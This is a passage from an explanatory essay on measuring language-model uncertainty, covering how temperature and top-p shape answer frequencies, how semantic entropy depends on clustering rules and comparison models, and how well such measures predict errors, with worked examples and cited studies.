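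This dependence doesn't disqualify sampling by itself, since we can sometimes correct for a setting we know. When every answer is a single token, we can undo temperature by raising 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 to the power $T$ and rescaling, which gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can't undo top-p this way, because once a cut-off of 0.5 has removed Sydney, the sample is the same whether Sydney's probability was 0.3 or 0.01.

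### Longer answers

The simple rule fails once answers have more than one token. Suppose a model is asked to name a naturalist and begins its answer with "Alfred" 40% of the time and "Charles" 60% of the time. "Wallace" always follows "Alfred", while "Darwin" and "Lyell" are equally likely after "Charles". The table compares sampling at a temperature of 0.5 with squaring the probabilities of the complete answers.

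| Procedure | Alfred Wallace | Charles Darwin | Charles Lyell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Complete answers squared and rescaled | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Temperature 0.5 changes the first-token probabilities from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.31 and 0.69. Darwin and Lyell still split the larger share evenly at the second token, so each now has a probability of about 0.35. The answer that was most common at 0.4 is therefore the least common at 0.31. The lower temperature also raises the semantic entropy slightly, from 1.089 to 1.097 nats, although people usually lower the temperature to make a model more predictable.

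Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to sampling from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole sequences to a power. They call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to when each method rescales probabilities to sum to one. Temperature sampling does this at every token, while the power distribution does it once, over complete sequences. Temperature sampling therefore draws the first token without accounting for how its probability divides among continuations. As a result, a low temperature can favour an opening with many improbable continuations over one with a single probable continuation.

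Wording causes a similar problem even for one-token answers. Suppose Canberra's 0.6 consists of 0.3 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "canberra". At a temperature of 0.5, the three cities get 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, instead of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Two models with identical answer distributions at temperature 1 can therefore differ at 0.5, and we can't recover the original probabilities just from how often each semantic class came up at 0.5.

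### Is a temperature of 1 special?

Keeling and Street offer a reply to their own argument, which is that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may not be arbitrary. At that temperature, the output probabilities are the estimates the model reached through repeated correction of its errors. A top-p of 1 removes no tokens, so the program draws from the distribution the model learned. On this account, sampling distorts the readout only at other settings.

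A temperature of 1 matches training only because training computes the penalty from unscaled logits. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophy paper, notes that people typically use the temperature parameter when running a model and not when training it. If developers had divided the logits by 2 throughout training, the network could have learned logits twice as large, and the matching temperature would have been 2.

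For a base model, the match with training is a good reason to sample at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the next token, so training discourages probabilities that are too high or too low. Sampling at these settings preserves the resulting estimates, including the bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2's many improbable tokens together came up too often, so some of the spread may come from poor estimates of rare tokens, which have little to do with doubt about the answer.

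The argument is weaker after post-training, because reinforcement learning rewards outputs whether or not the resulting probabilities match the frequency of anything. In a common form of RLHF, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and they choose a number $\beta$ that sets the weight of the penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier model's distribution and $R$ the reward, the distribution that best meets this objective is

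$$\pi(y \mid q) \propto \pi_0(y \mid q)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that "Canberra" starts at a probability of 0.6 and gets a reward of 1, while the other answers get 0. With a $\beta$ of 2, its probability rises to 0.71, and with a $\beta$ of 0.5 it rises to 0.92. Real training only approximates this ideal, but $\beta$ acts much like a temperature. Unlike a sampling temperature, the developer's choice of $\beta$ changes the weights, so it still affects the samples a user draws at a temperature of 1.

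Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" a base model, meaning it concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. Karan and Du cite studies in which base models solved more problems than their post-trained versions when both had many attempts, though the post-trained versions did better with one. They also sampled from an approximation of the base model's power distribution, with no further training, and nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of maths problems. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) reports that recent analyses attribute much of the gain in reasoning to such sharpening. If these analyses are right, a base model and its post-trained version could have much the same information about a question but give quite different answer frequencies at a temperature of 1.

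A temperature of 1 is still the only setting that leaves the probabilities in the weights unchanged. But Keeling and Street trusted this temperature because the probabilities are estimates corrected against errors, and after post-training that is no longer true in general. Someone could say that post-training changed the model's credences when it changed the weights, but we would need some other reason to treat the new probabilities as credences. In Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, a temperature of 2.5, rather than 1, brought the probabilities roughly into line with accuracy.

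A second difficulty is that the interfaces to commercial models often give researchers limited control. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) compares models whose providers offer different temperature ranges, so it reports one comparison over the full ranges and another over the range the models share. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for models that don't write a chain of thought and verbalised probabilities for reasoning models, so its figures for the two groups come from different kinds of measurement.

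According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI interface and vLLM, a program for running language models, typically return token probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, even when they sample tokens at a different temperature. For a one-token answer, a researcher could therefore work out the sampling temperature by comparing the reported probabilities with how often each answer appears over many samples. If the reported probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the frequencies settle at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the temperature was 0.5.

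Without the reported probabilities, the answers don't reveal the temperature setting, because a model that gave Canberra 0.78 at a temperature of 1 could produce the same sample. Asking the model is little help. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini, when asked to estimate its own sampling temperature, usually replied that it didn't have one. Keeling and Street's reply may therefore be right in principle but impossible to apply to a closed model.

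Engineers who want to catch errors have no particular reason to use a temperature of 1. Kuhn and colleagues prefer 0.5 as a compromise, because higher temperatures make answers more varied, covering more of the possible meanings, but also less accurate. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy did best at 1.4, the highest of the four temperatures tested. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) states that low temperatures underestimate the model's uncertainty and high ones add noise unrelated to it. This assumes that there is a correct amount of uncertainty to measure, but the paper's experiment measured only how well each temperature separated accurate from inaccurate reasoning, and the lowest, 0.3, did best.

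### One set of weights, many distributions

So far we have assumed that a model has one true distribution over answers, which the sampling settings may distort. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, distinguish two views of the distribution we sample from. On the first, we get each answer's probability by multiplying the model's own next-token probabilities. On the second, those probabilities are inputs to a sampling algorithm of our choice, and the model and the algorithm together define the distribution. We may have no formula for this second distribution, but we can still estimate it by drawing samples.

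*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) provides a common notation for both. It represents text generation as a sampling tree that branches at every token, with a probability on each branch. In the example of the naturalists, "Alfred" and "Charles" are the first two branches, and the probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The complete tree also covers the wording of the prompt before the answer and a reader's interpretation after it.

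Two kinds of function then specify what to measure. A filter selects which paths to include, and an objective defines how similar any two paths are. For semantic entropy, one filter selects complete answers to a prompt, and the objective groups them by meaning. Since nobody can examine the entire tree, a second filter counts how many times each path appeared in the sample. Kernel language entropy uses an objective that assigns degrees of similarity instead of forming separate groups.

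Temperature changes the probabilities on the branches. Herbold and Lemmerich conclude that, in terms of uncertainty, choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". Using top-p to generate text changes which branches the text can come from. If a researcher uses top-p only to make an estimate manageable, the original tree stays the same and the researcher ignores its rarer branches. Herbold and Lemmerich say that there is only a limited understanding of how these two uses of sampling are related.

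The second view is the natural one for someone who wants to know how reliable a product is. If a chatbot runs at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, its users get answers from that distribution, and a study at temperature 1 would describe a system they never use. On this view, changing the temperature also doesn't distort anything, because Canberra's probability is 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 1, and each figure is correct for the system at that setting.

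This view is harder to combine with credences. The same weights would belong to one system that is 78% confident in Canberra and another that is 60% confident, and a user could switch between them by moving a slider. People normally become more confident because they get new evidence or think again, and moving the slider involves neither.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats a model's probabilities as measurements that need calibrating before they can inform a decision. In a made-up medical example, a model assigns a total probability of 0.60 to phrases that mean a patient needs urgent attention, and calibration converts this to a probability of 0.51 that the patient does. Dixon calibrates against reference probabilities that don't depend on the language model, and disclaims access to the model's "true belief". Nobody has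 an equivalent reference for a model's credences, so we can't use the method to find which temperature would reveal them.

### Averaging over chains of thought

A chain of thought further complicates the readout view, because the overall probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain that could come before it. The forward pass at the end of the question gives probabilities for the first token of the chain, and the one at the end of a finished chain gives the probability of an answer after that chain alone. No single forward pass gives the sum. The weights determine it, much as the rules of backgammon determine how often a random player would win from a given position, but finding it takes many sampled chains, just as finding the win rate takes many games.

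Sun and Zhang's theorem implies that sampling complete responses at a temperature of 1 still estimates the sum without bias, because the chain is just a long stretch of text before the pivot. They also prove that their method, averaging the probabilities at the pivot, is never noisier than counting answers. In their study of simulated shoppers, it needed only about a twentieth of the computation. The saving is large when several answers are still likely at the pivot. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.5 there in every run, a single run is enough.

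With long chains of thought, much of this saving may disappear. In the earlier case, half of the chains contain a slip and each chain makes its own conclusion 99% likely, so the right answer has a probability of 0.99 at the end of half the runs and 0.01 at the end of the rest. The variance of one such probability is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a single vote. Recording the probabilities therefore saves almost nothing, because the chain has already settled the answer by the time the model states it.

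The decoding settings apply to every token in the chain, and small changes can build up. Suppose that at each of 100 steps there is a 5% chance of writing "Wait", after which the model would check its work. With unmodified sampling, "Wait" has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once. With a top-p of 0.9, it never appears if the probabilities of the more likely tokens add up to 0.9 at each step. This changes how the model arrives at its answers, and nobody could predict the effect on the answer frequencies from the probabilities at the final token.

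A woman who has just worked through a calculation may be 99% confident of the result, even if she would get it wrong in half of her other attempts. We would normally say that her credence is 0.99 and that the 50% measures how reliable her arithmetic is. If she knew her record, she might have predicted a 50% chance of success beforehand, but that would have been a separate judgement about herself. Anyone who treats a reasoning model's answer frequency as its credence has to explain why the model's credence corresponds to the 50% rather than the 99%.

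### Comparing frequencies with token probabilities

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, compared what eight models produced with the probabilities the models gave each token. They specified a distribution in the prompt, such as 70% for the number 2 and 10% each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a list of hundreds of numbers that followed it. In a flatter version with nine numbers, 4 had a probability of 20% and the others 10% each. They ran each task ten times per model at temperature 1.

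The frequencies in the lists were close to the models' token probabilities averaged over all the steps. The mean gap per number was between 0.003 and 0.040, depending on the model and the task. This is mathematically expected at a temperature of 1, so it mostly confirms that the programs drew tokens correctly. The lists matched the requested distribution less closely, with a gap per number between 0.04 and 0.16 in the 70% task.

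The models differed more at individual steps. Those that Gu and colleagues call D-models (for deterministic), including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave nearly all the probability at a typical step to one number, although the number changed from step to step. In the flatter task, Llama's probabilities were within 0.026 of the target per number when averaged over the list, but 0.193 away at a typical step. A model that gave one number a probability of 1 at every step would be about 0.2 away. E-models (for exploratory), such as Mistral Small and GPT-4o, usually gave probabilities closer to the requested ones at each step. In the flatter task, Mistral Small's probabilities were 0.022 from the target when averaged over the list and 0.048 away at a typical step.

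Gu and colleagues examined whether D-models keep their lists balanced by raising the probability of numbers that have come up too rarely. They found almost no correlation between how far a number's count had fallen short and the next change in its probability, and suggest that these models may follow an overall plan instead. Raising the temperature also flattened the D-models' probabilities less than the E-models'. A temperature other than 1 may therefore change one model's spread much more than another's, which makes their answer frequencies hard to compare.

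Each number in these lists can depend on the numbers before it, whereas self-consistency and semantic entropy sample each answer independently. If a D-model started every new conversation by giving the number 2 a probability close to 1, a hundred separate conversations would produce 2 almost every time, even if a single list of a hundred numbers contained the requested 70% of 2s. The variety within one response therefore can't be used to measure the spread across repeated responses.

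## How much depends on which answers count as the same?

Suppose a researcher asks a model when people first landed on the Moon, and it answers "1969" five times and "July 1969" five times. If only the year matters, all ten answers count as the same and the entropy is 0. If the clustering rule requires two answers to entail each other, the answers form two classes, because "1969" doesn't entail "July 1969". The entropy is then 0.69 nats, even though the weights, prompt and decoding settings haven't changed.

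### When can a program sort answers into classes?

A program can sort answers into separate classes only if its relation of sameness has three properties, which Liu (2025) sets out in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*. The relation must be reflexive (every answer is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). A relation with these properties is called an equivalence relation. Every equivalence relation divides a set of answers into classes that don't overlap, and every such division defines an equivalence relation.

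Many equivalence relations could determine which answers count as the same. One is identical spelling, but it separates "Canberra" from "It's Canberra". According to Liu, Kuhn and colleagues treat two texts as equivalent if one is true if and only if the other is. Taken literally, this is far too loose, because "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Melbourne" are both false and so would count as the same. The two texts must be true in exactly the same possible circumstances, which means that each entails the other.

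Mutual entailment is an equivalence relation, but a program's judgements of it may not be. Suppose a model gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 320, 325 and 330 metres, and the comparison model (the program that decides whether two answers match) accepts heights within five metres of each other. Then 320 matches 325 and 325 matches 330, but 320 doesn't match 330. If the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each class, the grouping depends on the order of the answers.

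| Order of answers | Classes | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 325, 320, 330 | 320, 325 and 330 together | 0 |
| 320, 325, 330 | 320 and 325; 330 alone | 0.64 |
| 330, 325, 320 | 330 and 325; 320 alone | 0.64 |

Liu reports that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. One remedy is to enforce transitivity, as Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) do in *HEDGE*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images. Their program links every pair of answers that entail each other, then merges all answers connected by a chain of links. The three heights then form one class in any order. However, one false match can now join two large classes. Suppose five answers mean Canberra and five mean Sydney, and the comparison model has a 2% chance of wrongly matching each of the 25 pairs that mix the two cities. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one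 false match, which would merge the two classes and reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0.

Liu proposes semantic spectral entropy, a method that tolerates isolated mistakes. A language model judges whether each pair of answers is equivalent. Liu treats these judgments as noisy, with probability $p$ of a reported match if the answers are equivalent and a different probability $q$ if they aren't. The reported matches link the answers into a network, and spectral clustering looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network to give each answer a position, so that answers with many links in common lie close together, and then divides the positions into $K$ groups. One false link among 25 would make little difference. The entropy is calculated from the number of answers in each group, so the method doesn't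 need token probabilities.

Liu proves that, as the number of texts grows, this entropy converges to the value computed from the true classes. If the classes are of similar size and the error rates stay constant, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The proof assumes that no class is too small and that $K$ is known, though in practice a program has to estimate it. It also assumes that the comparison model makes its mistakes at random, at the same rate for every pair of the same kind. A comparison model that always separates one-word answers from full sentences breaks this assumption, and a larger sample would then only make the wrong classes more stable. The theorem is about large samples, but semantic entropy usually relies on about ten answers.

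### Finer classes mean higher entropy

We can calculate exactly how much entropy changes when a program splits or merges classes. Suppose each coarse class $c$ divides into finer classes $f$. The probability of a fine class is $P(c)\,P(f \mid c)$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the entropy separates into two parts:

$$H(\text{fine}) = H(\text{coarse}) + \sum_c P(c)\,H(\text{fine} \mid c)$$

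This is the chain rule for entropy. The second part is the average entropy within the coarse classes, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't be negative, so merging classes never raises the entropy.

Of the six Canberra answers in the earlier example, three were just "Canberra" and three were longer ("It's Canberra" twice and "The capital is Canberra" once). If the comparison model separates the one-word answers from the longer ones, Canberra's class of 0.6 splits evenly, which adds 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42 nats. The entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31, and the top frequency falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as Sydney's. Treating the top frequency as the model's confidence would make the model seem half as confident, although neither the model nor its ten answers had changed. The table shows the same answers under five clustering rules, from coarsest to finest.

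| What counts as the same | Entropy (nats) | Top frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any Australian city | 0 | 1 |
| The national capital, or any other city | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| The same city | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| The same city, with bare and longer Canberra answers apart | 1.31 | 0.3 |
| The same wording | 1.50 | 0.3 |

If a program wrongly counted one of the three Sydney answers as different from the other two, the entropy would rise by 0.19 nats, but the frequency of the most common answer would stay at 0.6.

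These shifts can make it harder to catch errors, because some questions invite more varied wording than others and so gain more entropy. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every question gained the same amount. Suppose a model answers one question correctly ten times, half the time in one word and half in a sentence. If the comparison model splits these answers into two groups, the question scores 0.69 nats. Another question, on which nine answers agree and one differs in meaning, scores only 0.33, so the model appears less certain about the question it answered with the same meaning every time.

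### Detail, partial answers and refusals

In the Moon example, a looser rule could match "1969" with "July 1969". The biography experiment in the *Nature* paper used such a rule, accepting entailment in one direction if there was no contradiction. Under this rule, "1969" matches both "July 1969" and "November 1969", which contradict each other. So matching isn't transitive even if the comparison model makes no mistakes.

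The meaning of a partial answer can be unclear. If a model is asked who discovered the structure of DNA and answers "Watson", the answer might mean that Watson was one of the discoverers, in which case "Watson and Crick" entails it. It might also mean that Watson did it alone, in which case the two answers conflict. A comparison model that is given only the text can't reliably distinguish these meanings.

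If we care about one particular proposition, we don't need to sort the answers into classes. For example, half of the ten answers entail that people first landed on the Moon in July 1969, and the other half are compatible with it. The share of answers in its favour is therefore between 0.5 and 1, depending on what the model would have added if asked for the month. A range is less convenient than a single number, but using one avoids counting a lack of detail as disagreement.

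Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" five times and "I don't know" five times. If refusals are their own class, the entropy is 0.69 and the frequency of "Canberra" is 0.5. If the researcher discards them, the entropy is 0 and the frequency is 1. If all ten answers are refusals, putting them in their own class also gives an entropy of 0. The biography experiment avoided this result with its special rule for refusals.

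"I don't know" describes the speaker and is compatible with any city being the capital, so it is a mistake to count it as a rival answer to "Canberra". But discarding it treats the model as completely confident even though it declined to answer half the time. Reporting a range for Canberra, from 0.5 to 1, seems fairer. Even the range may mislead if developers have trained the model to decline certain topics, since its refusals may then have little to do with doubt.

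No sensible clustering rule can remove the spread that arises when a question has many correct answers with different meanings. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions. One of them, which asks for a piece by Beethoven, has up to 722 correct answers. Counting the possible answers wouldn't correct for this spread either. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 100 times, the number of classes it produced correlated only weakly with the number of correct answers.

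### How the question changes the comparison

How much detail matters can depend on the question. "1969" and "July 1969" give the same answer to a question about the year of the Moon landing, but only "July 1969" answers a question about the month. This is another reason to give the comparison model the question as well as the answers.

The practical benefit of this is less clear. Gautam and colleagues recommend adding the question when answers are one-word labels such as "yes" or "polyp", and leaving it out when answers are longer, because a long shared opening can make different answers look alike. But their results for one-word labels are mixed. One of their methods compares answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. With this method, adding the question lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.65 for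 the model Qwen2.5-VL on radiology images, but raised it from 0.65 to 0.71 for the model LLaVA-Med on endoscopy images.

### How well do comparison models work?

Hoche and colleagues argue that the usual comparison models are poor at judging whether two answers to a question state the same fact. To show this, they collected pairs of answers whose relationship they already knew.

One test ran a general-purpose sentence encoder, a network that produces embeddings, on 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other was a copy in which a language model had changed only the key fact, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The embeddings of these contradictory answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The encoder responded mainly to the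 topic and wording that the answers shared.

Some methods instead take embeddings from inside the model that produced the answers, usually at the last token. Hoche and colleagues found 491 pairs in which a right and a wrong answer ended in the same four words, such as two sentences that differ only in whether Heath Ledger or Jack Nicholson "played the role in the film". The embeddings in each pair had an average similarity of 0.87, apparently because the shared ending dominated them.

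Entailment models tend to make the opposite mistake. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the year of publication. The average probability of entailment, taken over both directions, was only 0.29. This is partly because the definition requires entailment in both directions, and the short answer doesn't entail the date. But the longer answer should entail the shorter one, and if the model had always given that direction a probability of 1, the average would have been at least 0.5. The model also gave an average of 0.27 to pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", where the sentence only adds information already in the question. Hoche and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on complete, well-formed sentences.

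They then trained a replacement, an encoder that reads each answer together with its question. To get training data, they sampled ten answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. Using the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, they trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to two right answers and dissimilar embeddings to a right and a wrong one. The encoder is also faster because it processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair. It takes about 0.03 seconds per question, while comparing pairs takes more than a second.

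Hoche and colleagues tested the new encoder on six other models, three of which answer questions about images. They used three question sets for each model and sampled 20 answers per question. They put the encoder into seven existing uncertainty measures without changing anything else in them. (One of the seven uses a single answer, and there the encoder only changes how much weight each token gets.) AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 comparisons. Averaged over models and question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the best measure with the new encoder reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing one.

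Hoche and colleagues take these gains as support for their view that the comparison model matters more than the formula applied to its output. But changing the formula also helped, even with the entailment model still in place, where kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy. That gain of 0.07 is about as large as the smallest gains from the new encoder on the sampling-based measures.

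Hoche and colleagues also report an apparent conflict with the *Nature* paper, which found that switching between existing comparison models made little difference. They think this is because none of the available models were suitable. The form of the answers may be another reason. The *Nature* researchers asked for a single brief sentence, so the answers looked alike. Hoche and colleagues set no limits on length or form, which allowed a mixture of names and sentences, and entailment models handle such mixtures badly.

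Their detailed results fit this explanation. The new encoder raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.58 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only from 0.64 to 0.67 on ADVQA, a set of difficult questions about images. With the entailment model, one language model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, asked for answers as brief as possible and got an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on TriviaQA from semantic entropy with an entailment model. They used different language models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

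### Better error detection may not mean better measurement

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on which answers were right, and the training data never included two wrong answers as a matching pair. This matters if we want to measure the model's state as well as predict its mistakes. Suppose a comparison model grouped all the right answers together but put each wrong answer in its own group, even when several meant the same thing. If a language model gave the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times in ten different wordings, it would get the highest possible entropy. AUROC would improve because wrong answers would get higher uncertainty scores, but the entropy would no longer show how consistently the model answered.

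Hoche and colleagues reply that their encoder learns to detect whether answers are equivalent, not whether they are true. They show that it gives a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that name Madrid as the capital of France, about the same as for two that name Paris. This doesn't settle much, because it is one question with one simple change of word order. Stronger evidence is that a version of the encoder trained and tested without the questions had an average AUROC of 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 with them. Without the question, nothing in the bare answer "Madrid" shows whether it is correct, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from recognising true answers. However, longer answers often repeat the question, so this result doesn't rule that out. A large set of wrong answers in varied wordings would be a more direct test.

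Even with a good encoder, someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same. When Hoche and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.66 to 0.75. They kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing a threshold by its performance on the test questions would have been unfair. Their results suggest that discrete semantic entropy predicts errors better with a stricter threshold, at least over this range, but they don't show that the stricter classes match the answers' meanings more closely.

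Other researchers choose the thresholds that best detect errors. Gautam and colleagues, for example, set the similarity threshold for their embedding method to the value that gives the highest AUROC. Even with this tuning, neither embeddings nor entailment was better overall. Entailment tended to do better on full-sentence answers, and embeddings did better on some sets of short labels.

Raveendran and colleagues tune their thresholds separately for each model and question set. One threshold limits the average distance between the answers in a class and the class's most central answer. Its selected values averaged 0.11 for Falcon 7B and 0.23 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, so two answers at the same distance could count as the same for one model and different for the other. The procedure also always divides the answers into at least two classes, unless all the embeddings are practically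 identical. A model that answers "Canberra" six times and "It's Canberra" four times will therefore have an entropy above zero. The method still had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, so a clustering rule can evidently be good at flagging errors without respecting sameness of meaning.

### Checking the classes against a person's

A more direct test is to compare a program's classes with a person's. McCabe and colleagues had a human annotator sort GPT-4o-mini's 100 answers to each of their 131 questions into classes by meaning. For each program, they measured the share of pairs of answers on which it agreed with the annotator about whether the two were the same.

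| Comparison method | Several meanings | One meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini judging entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa entailment model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Best embedding method | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Worst embedding method | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The columns separate questions where the annotator found several meanings from those where the annotator put all 100 answers in one class. Entailment did best on most measures of agreement, but one embedding method did slightly better on an alternative measure for questions with several meanings.

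Every disagreement in the right-hand column is a false split, and false splits can change the entropy and the top frequency even when agreement is as high as 0.89. If a program divided 100 equivalent answers into groups of 94 and 6, it would agree with the annotator on 89% of pairs, but the entropy would be 0.23 nats instead of 0, and the top frequency would be 0.94 instead of 1.

The test also used a single annotator, so it doesn't measure how often two people would disagree about the same pairs. If people disagree on a tenth of them, we could hardly expect a program to do better. The answers are only a few words long, so they should be easier to sort than paragraphs.

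### Whose judgement of sameness should count?

Liu writes that users may define equivalence to suit their needs. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A quiz-setter who needs the year of the Moon landing can ignore the month, while a historian checking a chronology cannot. But an investigator comparing several models needs one rule for all of them, preferably chosen before they see which rule gives the best results.

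A number can depend on the asker's interests and still describe the model, just as it can with human credences. A woman can be 99% confident that the landing was in 1969 and 70% confident that it was in July 1969. These credences don't conflict, because they are in different propositions. The entropy of her credences would also depend on whether we divided the possibilities by year or by month. So the need to choose a clustering rule is no objection to the idea that a model has a credence in a proposition we specify in advance. But it does mean that talking about "the" uncertainty of a model on a topic, as though this were one number, is misleading.

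A model's answer frequencies still differ from her credences because they depend partly on how much detail the model tends to give. "July 1969" becomes less frequent when the model gives shorter answers, but her confidence in July doesn't fall when she chooses to say only "1969".

If we want to measure the model's own credences, we might think that two answers should count as the same when the model treats them as the same. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and answers "Mark Twain" five times and "Samuel Clemens" five times. Most people would count these as the same answer, because Twain was Clemens's pen name. But if the model has no information connecting the two names, it may treat them as competing answers, and grouping them would hide this by giving an entropy of 0.

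Philosophers have long argued about such cases. A reader who has never heard Twain's real name may be sure that Twain wrote the book and doubt that Clemens did. Robert Stalnaker defended the view that a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true. Since Twain and Clemens are the same man, this view implies that the two sentences express one proposition, on the usual understanding of names. The reader's doubt must then be about something else, such as whom the name "Clemens" refers to. Philosophers influenced by Gottlob Frege hold that the sentences express different thoughts, because a rational person can accept one and doubt the other. On Stalnaker's view, the ten answers belong in one class whatever the model knows. On the Fregean view, the right classes depend on how the model represents the two names.

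The coarser view has trouble with mathematics. "17 × 24 = 398" and "17 × 24 = 418" are both false in every possible circumstance, so on this view they are the same proposition, and strictly speaking each entails the other. All wrong answers to an arithmetic problem would then be in one class. Self-consistency avoids this by comparing the numbers themselves, which distinguishes propositions more finely than the coarser view allows.

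We could try to find out a model's own standard of sameness by asking it. McCabe and colleagues in effect did this, for a different purpose, when they used GPT-4o-mini to compare its own answers. Its verdicts differed from the annotator's on 16% of pairs where there were several meanings and on 20% where there was only one. Some of these differences might reflect the model's own standard and others may be mistakes, but we can't tell which are which from the figures. The verdicts are also outputs themselves, so they can change with the prompt and the decoding settings. They may not be transitive either, in which case they wouldn't sort the answers into classes.

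## How well does the spread of answers predict errors?

Testing whether semantic entropy predicts a model's errors doesn't require knowing which answers the model itself treats as the same. Researchers collect questions with known answers, compute the entropy of the model's answers to each, and check whether entropy is higher for the questions the model gets wrong. They usually summarise the result as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

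### The 2024 results

OATML published the best-known test in *Nature*. It used five question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school-level maths problems (SVAMP). The researchers put 400 questions from each set to six models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They withheld the background passages that come with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. GPT-4 judged whether each model's main answer matched the reference answer.

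The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its main answer, given the other answers and up to 20 worked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the ten answers, not grouped | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

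Semantic entropy did about equally well for every model family and size, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so it might catch up in more capable ones. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy also beat P(True) overall on GPT-4's biographies, in which 45 of the 150 claims were false. But when the researchers discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most suspect, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

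An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but far from perfect. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flags 20% of the right answers would then catch about 62% of the wrong ones. If a model got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, refusing to answer the flagged questions would remove about 185 wrong answers and 140 right ones. The error rate on the remaining questions would fall from 30% to 17%.

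### Later comparisons

Later studies have produced a much wider range of scores. Hoche and colleagues found an average of only 0.61 for semantic entropy with the usual comparison model. In 2026, Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks. They used older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) because one of the tasks relies on responses from those models that people had already checked by hand. The table shows average AUROCs for semantic entropy and two scores that take much less compute: the probability of the single response being checked, and its length in tokens.

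| Task | What counts as an error | Semantic entropy | Response probability | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreciseWikiQA | Wrong short answer | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | Long answer with too few supported claims | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | Going along with a question about something that doesn't exist | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
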